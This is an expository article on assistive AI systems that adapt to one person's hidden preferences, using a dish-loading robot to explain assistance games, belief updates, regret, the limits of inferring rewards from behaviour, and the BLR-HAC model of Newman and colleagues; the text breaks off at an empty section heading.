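# Adapting assistive AI to one person while helping them, compared with zero-shot performance

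## Background: helping someone whose preferences are hidden

An assistive AI system is a robot or program that helps a person reach their own goal, usually without knowing at the start exactly what they want. It can rely on a first guess learned from many other people. Its zero-shot performance is how well it helps a new person with that guess, before any part of the system has been updated for them. It can also change what it does as it observes the person and receives corrections, which researchers call test-time adaptation. Many systems do some of both, and how much adaptation adds to a good first guess is an open question.

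A robot can help load a dishwasher by putting each dish the person picks on a shelf. If the shelf is wrong, the person moves the dish. Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) built a simulated assistant around this exchange in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*. In their illustration, the robot misplaces a dish, the person moves it, and the robot then puts the next, similar dish on the bottom shelf, where this person likes blue things to go. The person moved the dish to get it in the right place, and the robot learned the preference from that correction without being told a rule. General skill at loading dishwashers would not have revealed this preference, because sorting by material is as valid as sorting by size.

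*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary for such problems in reinforcement learning, which is machine learning that trains systems by reward. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here which dishes sit where and which dish the person has just picked. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, say 1 when a dish lands on the shelf the person wanted and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, here one loaded dishwasher. The usual aim is to find a policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

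### A shared reward that only the person can see

The dish robot's problem is unusual because the reward depends on something only the person knows. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this situation as a game between two players who want the same outcome. Later authors call this an assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the same structure to train an assistant for people building houses in the video game Minecraft.

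The game starts with a state s₁ and a preference θ drawn from a distribution p(s₁, θ). Only the person sees θ. At every step, the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant takes an action aᴿ. Both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the world moves to its next state. The assistant's *best response* to a given person is the policy that maximizes the expected sum of these rewards. Sharing a reward doesn't require the assistant to want the same things for itself. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should help that person get coffee, but should not want any itself.

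An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second decision-maker, who gains if the robot learns and so has a reason to teach it. In their example, the person first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

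A person with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that interprets this as ordinary work can infer only that θ is above one half. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, the robot's best choice is to make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this person. If the person had instead made one of each, giving up 0.04 in value, a robot that interpreted the hint correctly would have made 50 of each, worth 50. People may therefore do some things in front of an assistant to teach it, and a system that treats every action as ordinary work can misread them.

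### Why the best action depends on the history

A decision problem is *partially observable* when the policy cannot observe some part of the state that affects the reward or what happens next. The dish robot faces such a problem even if it can see every plate and shelf perfectly, because it cannot observe θ.

Suppose 70 per cent of the people in the robot's training data sort by size, with small dishes on top and large ones at the bottom. The other 30 per cent sort by colour, with blue at the bottom and white on top. The new person picks a small blue bowl. Size is the better bet, so the robot puts the bowl on top, and the person moves it to the bottom. Say that someone who sorts by colour would make this correction nine times in ten, and someone who sorts by size only one time in ten, by a slip. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that this person sorts by colour:

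(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

When the person picks a small blue cup, the bottom shelf is now the better one, although the choice is the same as it was for the bowl. If the person leaves the cup there, the same error rates raise the probability to about 0.97, so an uncorrected placement is also evidence. The half-full dishwasher preserves some of this record, but it doesn't show which dishes the person moved, and emptying the machine erases the record.

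For this reason, Laidlaw and colleagues define the assistant's policy over the whole history of states and actions, hₜ, rather than the current state alone. This history contains no rewards, so the dish robot has to work out its reward from what the person does. In the standard problem Beck and colleagues describe, the learner sees its reward after each step.

The robot does not need the full history. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, its probability distribution over θ. In the example, the number 0.79 can replace the full record of what happened with the bowl. Few large neural networks compute such a number explicitly. Run and Ding point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) that a network need not represent the belief at all, as long as some computation inside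 it has the same effect.

### Fixed parameters, changing behaviour

A trained policy can be written π_w(a | s, h), where w stands for the parameters learned in training. Zero-shot performance is how well the policy does with a new person while w stays unchanged. The policy can adapt to that person in two ways. *In-context adaptation* also leaves w unchanged, but the policy's actions change as the history h grows. *Parameter updating* changes w using data from this person alone, typically by a step such as w′ = w − α∇L, where L measures the policy's errors on those data and α sets the size of the step.

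Zero-shot performance and in-context adaptation are often confused because they overlap. A dish robot with a memory and frozen parameters w may put a small blue bowl on top and later put a small blue cup at the bottom, because its memory has changed even though w has not. A tester who scores the robot's first dishwasher load with a new person could fairly label the result zero-shot, but part of the score comes from adapting to that person. Only the first few decisions, made while the history is nearly empty, show how good the robot's initial guesses are without that adaptation.

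A policy that has a memory may not use it. Run and Ding propose checking this directly by holding the current observation fixed, supplying two different histories, and seeing whether the actions differ. The actions must also earn more reward when the history contains better evidence about the present task.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, extend this logic to systems that store what they learn in different places. A tester can remove the supplied examples, clear the network's running internal state, block the retrieval of old episodes, or restore the weights from before adaptation. If performance then falls, the gain came from whatever the tester took away. *VLRLA* (2026) reports such a test on a robot policy that adapts in context. With access to its history, the policy succeeded more often as episodes accumulated. When the experimenters set the history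 to zero, success stayed near zero. When they repeatedly supplied the first episode's history, success rose once and then levelled off, which shows that the policy needed new evidence and not just a longer input.

The loose use of "zero-shot" goes back to research on teamwork. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Bowling and McCracken introduced the study of teammates who have never coordinated in 2005. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) made this a formal challenge, called *ad hoc teamwork*, with pick-up soccer among strangers as a model. A good player is expected to assess its teammates during the game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studied a narrower case, in which separately trained agents meet once and have no time to update their policies. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho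 and colleagues, 2022) classes this *zero-shot coordination* as a special case of ad hoc teamwork. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) describes it as coordination "without adaptation". That description is more accurate for an agent's parameters than for its behaviour, since Hu and colleagues' policies take the history of actions and observations as input and so can respond to what a partner does.

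### Reading a learning curve

A robot can adapt within an episode, such as one dishwasher load, or across episodes. If it adapts within a load, it places the last dishes better than the first. If it adapts across loads, it starts tomorrow's load better than it started today's. A system can do either without the other. If the designers wipe its memory after each load, it may improve during every load but start the next one from the same guess. If it updates only between loads, it will repeat a mistake until the dishwasher is full and avoid it the next day.

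Experimenters also have to decide whether early mistakes count. Beck and colleagues note that some designs ignore the rewards from an initial set of exploration episodes, while others count reward from the first step. Mistakes by a robot in someone's kitchen normally count from the start, because the person has to move each dish it misplaces.

A learning curve plots performance with one partner, real or simulated, against time. Its starting level shows how good the first guess was, and its slope shows how fast the system improves with this partner. Where the curve flattens, the system has reached its limit, which may be well below perfect performance. For example, a robot that can represent only size and colour rules will never fully satisfy someone who sorts dishes by owner. Averaging over many partners can mislead. If half of them see a sudden jump, at different times, and the other half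 see no gain, the average curve looks like slow improvement for everybody.

Another way to measure adaptation is a preference switch test, in which the experimenter changes the partner's preference, or swaps the partner, without notice. For example, two robots might each load a dishwasher ten times, with a switch after the fifth load. One places 90 per cent of dishes correctly in every load before the switch and 50 per cent in every load after it. The other scores 50, 70, 75, 75 and 80 per cent before the switch, then drops back to 50 and repeats the same sequence. Both average 70 per cent, but the first robot guessed the initial preference by luck and had no way to recover after the switch.

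Run and Ding warn that average reward hides this difference, and they suggest also reporting recovery time, the number of steps from the change until performance, averaged over a short window, reaches a chosen fraction of what a system given the current preference would achieve.

### Regret

Regret puts the cost of not knowing into one number. It is the reward lost compared with a system that knew the preference from the start. If that informed system earns r*ₜ at step t and the actual system earns rₜ, cumulative regret after T steps is

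Regret(T) = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

For the person above who sorts by colour, each correct placement scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0. The informed robot scores 1 every time. Of the other two robots, one always follows the size rule. The second starts with that rule but switches to colour after the first correction, which is the better choice given the probabilities above.

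| Dish | Shelf the person wants | Fixed robot's choice | Fixed robot's regret so far | Adapting robot's choice | Adapting robot's regret so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small blue bowl | Bottom | Top | 1 | Top | 1 |
| 2. Large blue plate | Bottom | Bottom | 1 | Bottom | 1 |
| 3. Small blue cup | Bottom | Top | 2 | Bottom | 1 |
| 4. Large white platter | Top | Bottom | 3 | Top | 1 |

The two robots have the same zero-shot performance. They also have the same regret after two dishes, because the large blue plate belongs at the bottom under either rule. From the third dish on, the fixed robot's regret grows whenever the two rules disagree, while the adapting robot's stays at 1. A better first guess would have prevented the first loss for both robots. Newman and colleagues describe the same two ways to keep regret low: choosing good initial actions and adapting to the person's behaviour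 as it accumulates.

A regret score depends on what the agent is compared with. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) define *adaptation regret* for the cooperative card game Hanabi as the difference between an agent's score and that of a best response to the same partner, summed over the adaptation period. Even the best response may score poorly with a clumsy partner, and that part of a low score adds nothing to the agent's regret. When the preference changes, the comparison has to change too, or a system that has stuck with the old preference will look better than it is. Run and Ding call this version *dynamic regret*.

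All of these measures require the tester to know what the partner wanted. The tester knows this for a simulated partner because they wrote down its θ in advance. A real person's θ is as hidden from the tester as it is from the robot, so the tester has to use observable substitutes, such as the number of dishes the person moved.

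## Why a good first guess is not enough

Newman and colleagues built their dish-placing assistant because they thought a policy learned from other people would fail too many new users. Their argument can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. People's preferences about everyday tasks are too many and too varied for any training set to cover.
2. People develop new preferences as they repeat a task, and their old ones drift, so even a complete survey would go out of date.
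3. The person who receives the help decides what counts as success. A full, clean dishwasher can still be loaded wrongly.
4. A policy tuned for good average results across a population will therefore fail some of the people it meets.
5. What a person does during the task, including corrections, is evidence of what that person wants now.

So an assistant should use this evidence to change what it does while it is helping.

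The first two premises are empirical, and Newman and colleagues measured neither. They call the space of human preferences "almost boundless" and say it is probably impossible to capture in advance. The third premise separates assistance from ordinary teamwork, where everyone can agree on the score. Given the third premise, the fourth holds even if there are only two different preferences.

### A ceiling that more data cannot raise

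Suppose 60 per cent of people want a certain bowl on the top shelf and 40 per cent want it on the bottom. A robot meets someone new and knows nothing about them. If it chooses the top shelf with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1, where it equals 60 per cent. No amount of training data raises this number, because more data only makes the robot surer that the split is 60 to 40. The average also hides who pays for the errors. A robot that always chooses the top shelf is right every time for six people in ten and wrong every time for the other four.

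The robot can exceed this limit by learning from the person's reaction to the first bowl. If people reliably move a misplaced bowl and leave a well-placed one alone, the robot places every later bowl correctly. Its average accuracy over ten bowls is then 96 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a robot that never changes. If people react wrongly one time in ten, expected accuracy on the second bowl is still 90 per cent after a single reaction.

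For choices with more options, the ceiling on a first guess's accuracy is the share of the most popular option among people the robot cannot tell apart. Any information that helps the robot tell them apart raises that ceiling, even if it isn't a correction. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015) proposed that a tidying robot first look at how its owner has already filled the shelves.

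They also tested how well one rule for everyone works when tastes differ. Fifteen people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes, and the researchers tried to predict which pairs of toys each person would keep together. Predicting the average of everyone's answers gave an F-score of about 0.89 (F-score is a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1). A method that also used some of the person's own answers reached about 0.98. The average did well on pairs that people treated alike but failed on the others. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the personal method, because the 750 "users" in the training table were partial copies of the same 15 people.

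### How unbounded are preferences?

The hardest task in Newman and colleagues' simulation has 25 objects and 25 places that each hold one object, so there are 25! (about 1.6 × 10²⁵) possible arrangements. The size of that number alone is weak evidence that an assistant needs to adapt to the person it helps.

Quick adaptation would fail as thoroughly as a first guess if preferences had no structure. If a person's preferred arrangement were a random pick from all 25! possible ones, the robot would learn from each correction only where one object goes, and that this place is taken. Its chance of being right would be 1/25 for the first object, 1/24 for the second and so on, which adds up to about 3.8 correct placements in the first load. Adaptation would help only in the next load, and only if the person wanted exactly the same arrangement again.

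At the other extreme, suppose everybody sorts by size, colour, material or owner. The dishes can still go in a vast number of places, but two well-chosen corrections could be enough to find the rule.

Abdo and colleagues offer a model that lies between these cases. They predict how strongly person j wants to keep pair i together as

r = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here μ is the average rating, bᵢ measures how often people in general keep this pair together, and bⱼ measures how readily this person groups things. The last term multiplies each of three numbers describing the pair by the matching number describing the person's taste, and adds the products. The 26 toys form 325 pairs, but once the robot has learned the shared parts from other people, it needs to find only four numbers for a new person, bⱼ and the three that describe their taste. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*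 (2025) uses the same idea for chatbots, where each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base rewards that all users share.

A robot can therefore learn a person's preferences from a few corrections only under certain conditions. A correction about one object must carry information about others, and the pattern linking them must be one the robot learned from earlier people or one simple enough to learn from scratch. Different preferences must lead to different behaviour in situations that actually come up, and a preference must last long enough for the robot to use it. On this view, population data and adaptation complement each other, because the population supplies the pattern and the person's behaviour shows where they fit within it. The robot will need many more corrections from someone whose tastes fall outside the pattern.

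Newman and colleagues' simulated people fit such a pattern well, since their preferences come from four clusters. Even so, the best pretrained model placed only 41.2 per cent of the objects correctly in the 25-object task before any parameter updates. A good part of the shortfall can come from the model rather than from missing information about the person, since other models trained on the same data scored as low as 9.6 per cent. The best score is therefore not necessarily the ceiling.

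### Wider training, and a case where adaptation added nothing

Training better models on data from more people will shrink the gap wherever the errors come from preferences that the training data missed or the model learned badly. It won't change the 60 per cent limit in the bowl example, because that example already assumes a perfect model of the population.

How much of the gap is of this second kind has to be measured, and recent evidence from chatbots is discouraging for adaptation. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted models that predict which of two responses a user will prefer. The models scored responses by adding a personal deviation for each user to a rule that everyone shared. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions on either of two collections of real judgements, PRISM and Community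 Alignment. On Community Alignment, deleting it changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers also held out 60 users and learned a deviation for each from 5 to 50 examples, but this never beat the shared rule. With five examples it was about 1.2 points worse, because the personal part had fitted noise.

The method can find personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who disagreed strongly. The best single rule predicted their choices 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while rules fitted to each user reached 91 per cent. A single rule hits the same ceiling here as in the bowl example. They also planted two opposed groups in PRISM's real responses, and the personal rules recovered most of the difference.

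The null result shows that a plausible story about individual differences does not guarantee that adapting to each person will help, but it does not show that chatbot users all want the same thing. The shared rule was right about 67 per cent of the time on Community Alignment, and the remaining third may be noise or may include tastes that this kind of model cannot represent. A dish moved to a particular shelf is probably a clearer signal than a choice between two pieces of text, though that too needs testing.

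### Could the system simply ask?

A system that asks a person a question and changes its behaviour because of the answer is adapting to that person, so it no longer relies on its first guess alone. Asking is therefore an alternative to learning by watching the person.

Abdo and colleagues consider it highly impractical for a robot to keep asking its owner questions, and their toy experiment shows that the choice of questions matters. They grouped pairs of toys that people tend to treat alike and asked about one pair from each group. With 100 answers, the robot reproduced a person's complete arrangement 55 per cent of the time. When the questions were chosen at random, it needed at least 200 answers to pass 50 per cent. Even 100 questions is a lot to ask about 26 toys. Language-model agents can ask broader questions in ordinary words, which may reduce the number needed.

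An answer can also go out of date, or be wrong from the start. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before finding out that they like thrillers most. This person could not have named thrillers if asked on the first evening, and watching their early choices would have misled an assistant too.

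### What behaviour cannot settle

The fifth premise, that behaviour is evidence of preference, has a deeper problem. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward from the behaviour it produces. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine the reward when nothing is known about how rational the person is.

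They describe a person as a reward R together with a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even if the robot knows π perfectly, and so can predict what the person would do in every situation, any reward is consistent with that policy, because one possible planner outputs π regardless of the reward.

When someone moves a blue bowl to the bottom shelf, three explanations fit every observation a robot could make. The person may want the bowl there and act sensibly. They may want it on the top shelf and reliably do the opposite of what they want. Or they may want nothing and move bowls by reflex.

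Choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour cannot distinguish what they want from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. If a pair (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair with both reversed, and reversing them adds very little to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is longer than several absurd ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. This second claim is a conjecture, and a weaker one, since showing that an account is long does not show that a shorter one exists. The reversal argument does not depend on it.

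An assistant therefore needs some assumption that it did not get from observation. For the dish robot, it is enough to assume that when people move a dish, they prefer the new place. The robot can then learn to put dishes where the person will leave them, without having to explain the person's mind. The assumption fails when someone makes systematic mistakes, such as always putting delicate glasses where they break, and would want the robot to do better than copy them.

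Most systems assume *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). A large β means that the person nearly always takes the best action. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that this assumption can badly distort the inferred reward when the person is biased, for example short-sighted. Modelling the right type of bias often made the inferred reward much more accurate, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong.

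Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong the model of the person can be. Their first result is bad news: an adversary can construct a tiny error in the model that leads to a very large error in the reward. Their second says that under a smoothness condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

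where the model's error is a standard measure of the difference between predicted and actual behaviour (the KL divergence), and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The condition, roughly, is that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it. They also assume that a single reward fits the data best, so they set the impossibility result aside and do not refute it.

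Even a correct planner leaves some ambiguity about a person's preferences, so *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) goes slightly too far in positing that behaviour plus knowledge of the person's irrationality is enough to deduce them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that adding a bonus for arriving in a state and taking it back on leaving, with suitable discounting, doesn't change the person's choices. Watching the person in two environments that respond to actions in sufficiently different ways fixes the reward up to a constant, but only if the planner is known. More environments therefore don't help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which the planner is unknown.

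An assistant may not need the whole reward, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied an observer who watches somebody still learning what they like. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can find the best action by predicting that the learner will repeat their last one, but it can't find out how much better that action is than the others. If the learner's choices instead settle into the Boltzmann pattern, the observer can also work that out from how often the learner chooses each action. An assistant can put away a bowl if it knows only the best shelf, but to decide whether the bowl should make room for a large saucepan, it needs to know how much better that shelf is than the others.

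### What theory guarantees in repeated assistance games

The argument so far is that adaptation can help. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) used a repeated version of the assistance game to study how well adaptation can be guaranteed to work.

As before, only the person sees θ, and the person and the assistant share the reward. In each of T rounds, the person acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and the assistant then learns the reward, a number between 0 and 1. The preference may change every round, in any pattern, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the first round.

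Because θ can be new each time, yesterday's preference may be useless today. What the assistant can carry forward is the meaning of the person's actions. The benchmark is accordingly the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one that maps preferences to the person's actions and one that maps those actions to the assistant's responses. The guarantee has the form

(1 − 1/e) × benchmark's total reward − actual total reward ≤ C × T^(3/4)

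up to logarithmic factors, where 1 − 1/e is about 0.632 and C depends on the number of available actions. Since T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If C were 1, it would be 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. When the two sides agree beforehand on a code by which the person can signal a change of plan, the bound improves to T^(1/2), or 0.01 per round in the same example.

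In the proof, the person's algorithm works out a good joint plan and rarely changes it. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each action the person can take, and each learner is built to follow a best response that shifts from time to time. Because the plan rarely changes, the assistant loses little performance while catching up.

The factor of 0.632 means the guarantee can be weak. Suppose the person wants the bowl on top in 60 per cent of rounds and has two gestures available. A perfect code would earn 1 in every round, but the general guarantee is only 0.632 in the long run, barely more than the 0.6 earned by always choosing the top shelf. A game this small can be solved exactly, but for large games, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. The difficulty arises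 when there are more preferences than signals, and the pair has to choose which responses will satisfy the most preferences.

Two of the assumptions are unrealistic for a kitchen. The dish robot receives no score after each placement, although a correction could serve as one. The guarantee also applies only when both the robot and the person follow the prescribed learning algorithm, and people loading a dishwasher don't.

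The guarantee also requires preferences to be fixed in advance. If an opponent can choose each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds, regret can grow in proportion to T whatever the person and the assistant do. With three preferences and two signals, they lose at least a sixth of a point per round on average. Ordinary people don't pick preferences to defeat an assistant, but Newman and colleagues point to evidence that a robot's help can affect what a person finally decides, and the guarantee doesn't cover preferences that respond to the assistant.

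## A household robot that learns from each correction

Newman and colleagues tested their argument with BLR-HAC (Bootstrapped Logistic Regression for Human Agent Collaboration), which combines a large neural network with a small linear model. The network can learn a good first guess from many people's choices, so it produces the linear model's starting weights. Without them, the linear model makes poor first guesses. After that, the person's corrections change only the linear model, which is quick to update. Changing the network's parameters in the middle of a task would take a lot of computation.

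### Earlier robots that people could push

A robot can accept a correction without learning from it. In *shared control*, a person and a robot arm carry out a motion together and take turns leading. The person can push the arm onto another path, but *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that the push doesn't change the robot's long-term behavior. In *shared autonomy*, the robot also infers the person's current goal. For example, when someone steers a complicated arm with a simple joystick, the robot works out which of several known goals they are aiming for and helps the arm towards it. The robot adapts within an episode, but only to goals it already knows.

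Other researchers treated the push as evidence of what the person wants. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) cites work by Jain and colleagues from 2015 on learning preferences from feedback during a task, and by Bajcsy and colleagues from 2017 on learning a robot's objective from physical contact. Suppose someone pushes a robot's arm to carry a coffee mug around a laptop instead of over it. The robot compares its planned path with the one the person chose, and gives more weight to keeping away from laptops. It can use that weight for the rest of the path and for the next mug. Newman and colleagues adapted their update rule from this research, but used it to choose where to put objects.

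### From a pick to a placement

Each simulated load starts with as many objects as empty places, and each place can hold one object. The simulated person picks an object, the robot places it, and the person corrects any mistake. This repeats until every object has a place.

The robot's estimate of the person's preference is a matrix θ, with one row per object and one column per place. A high number is a prediction that the person wants that object in that place. When the person picks an object, the robot chooses the place with the highest number in that object's row.

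The starting matrix comes from a transformer, a type of neural network that is good at finding patterns in sequences. Its input is the current state, the object the person has just picked, and a history of earlier picks and corrected placements. During training, the transformer outputs a matrix that determines a placement, and the training procedure compares this placement with the one the simulated person wanted. Training never uses anyone's true matrix, so the transformer learns to output matrices that lead to the right placements.

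After a correction, the linear model changes the matrix by the rule

θ ← θ − α(φ(aᴴ)φ(aᴿ) − φ(aᴴ)φ(aᶜ))

Here aᴴ is the object the person picked, aᴿ is the place the robot chose, aᶜ is the place the person moved the object to, and α sets the size of the change. The function φ turns an object or a place into a list of numbers. Newman and colleagues use *one-hot* codes, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With three objects, the codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying an object's code by a place's code gives a matrix with a single 1, in that object's row and that place's column.

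In an example with three objects, three places and α = 1, the person picks the blue bowl. The highest number in the bowl's row is 1.2, for the top shelf, so the robot puts the bowl there. The person then moves it to the bottom left, so the rule subtracts 1 from the bowl's number for the top shelf and adds 1 to its number for the bottom left.

| Object | Top shelf | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
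| Blue bowl | 1.2 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Blue cup | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| White plate | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the person leaves the bowl where the robot put it, aᴿ and aᶜ are the same, so the two products cancel and nothing changes. The robot therefore learns nothing from an uncorrected placement. Standard logistic regression would learn from every placement, raising the number for the right place and lowering the numbers for the others according to the probability the model had given each. The printed rule is closer to the perceptron, an older algorithm that changes its weights only after a mistake.

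Newman and colleagues tried values of 1, 5 and 10 for α and used 10, so each correction changes the difference between the two places' numbers by 20. Unless the starting numbers are very large, a single correction outweighs what the transformer had learned from other people about that object and those two places.

The robot chooses actions using QMDP, an approximation that treats the hidden preference as if it were about to become known. It therefore never places an object just to see how the person reacts. This limitation matters little here because the person's correction reveals the right place whichever wrong one the robot tried.

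### What the blue bowl teaches about the blue cup

Now the person picks the blue cup. The correction didn't change the blue cup's row, so the highest number there is still the 1.1 for the top shelf, which is free. The robot puts the cup on the top shelf. If the person wants blue things at the bottom, they have to correct the robot again.

In the paper's illustration, the robot places the next blue dish correctly after one correction. The linear update can't do this by itself, because in one-hot codes a blue bowl has no more in common with a blue cup than with a white plate. The codes for the two places on the bottom shelf also have nothing in common, so the robot can't even learn that the bowl belongs somewhere on the bottom shelf.

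The transformer could make the connection if people in the training data who wanted the bowl at the bottom usually wanted the cup there too. It could read the correction in its history and output a new matrix with a different row for the cup. But BLR-HAC probably doesn't run the transformer again after each correction. Newman and colleagues describe its output as the starting point for the linear model. They also say that choosing a place takes one operation per matrix entry, which is too few to include running a transformer. A new matrix would also overwrite the earlier corrections unless the system could combine the two, and the paper doesn't describe a way to do that.

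Newman's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, describes the procedure again, with the initialization before the loop over objects and the linear update inside it. The robot therefore changes its matrix after each correction, during the load. But the state records each object by its own identity and a single current place, so the same object doesn't come up twice in one load, and the robot won't use a corrected row again until the next load.

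In this task, the linear rule therefore improves placements only from one load to the next. The robot would make exactly the same placements if it saved its corrections and applied them together at the end of each load instead of updating in real time.

For a correction to help right away, similar objects must share codes. If the robot codes objects by colour and type, and places by shelf, then moving the blue bowl from top to bottom lowers the numbers linking "blue" and "bowl" to the top and raises those linking them to the bottom. The cup shares only its colour with the bowl, so its score falls by 1 for the top shelf and rises by 1 for both places at the bottom. Starting from the scores in the table, the top shelf drops to 0.1 and the free place at the bottom right rises to 1.2, so the robot now places the cup correctly.

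Newman compared the two kinds of code in another simulation in the thesis. The simulation started with eight preferences that put similar objects in similar places, then mixed in random preferences in five proportions, from none to 100 per cent. The simulated person corrected the robot over loads of one to six objects. When similar objects belonged together, both codes worked on familiar objects, though the robot learned slightly faster with the shared codes. It could apply what it had learned to new objects only with the shared codes. As the preferences became more random, the one-hot codes did better, because they can record that a favourite mug goes somewhere no other mug does.

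Some real preferences don't fit either code. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes household arrangement in terms of four considerations and validates a questionnaire about them in an online study with 63 participants. One consideration is whether things used for the same task end up together. A matrix that scores each object and place separately can learn the same fixed shelf for the coffee and the filters, but it can't represent the rule that the filters should go wherever the coffee is.

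### Accuracy before any updates

The training data came from 1,000 simulated people, whose preferences Newman and colleagues drew from four clusters. They kept 100 more simulated people for choosing settings and another 100 for the final test. The three environments had 5, 10 and 25 objects, and each had as many places as objects.

Newman and colleagues first compared four models whose parameters stayed fixed after training: a shallow linear model, a deep linear model, a multi-layer perceptron (a basic nonlinear network), and the transformer. The deep linear model had more layers than the shallow one but could still represent only linear relationships. Each model came in two versions, one that predicted a place directly and one that had to output an object-by-place matrix first. The researchers call the second version the model with a "prior" because it builds in an assumption about the form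 of preferences. The table gives the percentage of correct placements.

| Model | 5 objects, direct | 5 objects, matrix | 10 objects, direct | 10 objects, matrix | 25 objects, direct | 25 objects, matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow linear | 41.3 | 66.5 | 21.5 | 51.8 | 9.6 | 28.9 |
| Deep linear | 42.5 | 68.0 | 19.9 | 50.4 | 10.1 | 30.3 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 60.5 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 12.0 | 35.8 |
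| Transformer | 72.9 | 77.1 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 16.0 | 41.2 |

The transformer with a matrix did best in every environment. With 25 objects, the matrix helped more than the choice of network. Adding it raised the shallow linear model's accuracy by 19.3 percentage points, and replacing that model with a transformer added another 12.3. With 5 objects, the transformer beat the multi-layer perceptron by only 1.2 points, and the results have no error bars.

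The model that outputs a matrix had an advantage that it might not have with real people. Newman and colleagues generated each simulated person's choices from a hidden object-by-place matrix, using the same linear formula and one-hot codes as the learner. The model therefore started with the correct mathematical form and only had to learn the values in the matrix.

It is also unclear how much better than chance these scores are, because the paper doesn't state whether the models could choose places that were already filled. If they could, random choices would be right 20, 10 and 4 per cent of the time in the three environments. If they could choose only free places, random choices would be right about 46, 29 and 15 per cent of the time on average. Both linear models that predicted places directly scored below these higher rates, so those models, at least, were probably choosing among all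 the places. The best model's 41.2 per cent with 25 objects is about ten times the lower chance rate and less than three times the higher one.

Newman and colleagues call all these results zero-shot, and no parameters changed during the test. But the models received a history of up to 50 steps, including where the same simulated person had wanted earlier objects to go. The longest load has only 25 placements. Newman and colleagues don't say whether the history carried over from one load to the next. If it did, 50 steps would cover ten complete loads in the smallest environment. It is therefore unknown how much of each score comes from in-context adaptation.

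Accuracy is also a harsh measure for an assistant because, as Newman points out in the thesis, it counts a placement as an error even if the person would value it as much as the "correct" one. A robot that is right 41 per cent of the time could be making many mistakes that hardly matter, or a few that matter a great deal. Measuring regret would distinguish these cases, but the main experiments report only accuracy.

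### Twenty loads with the same person

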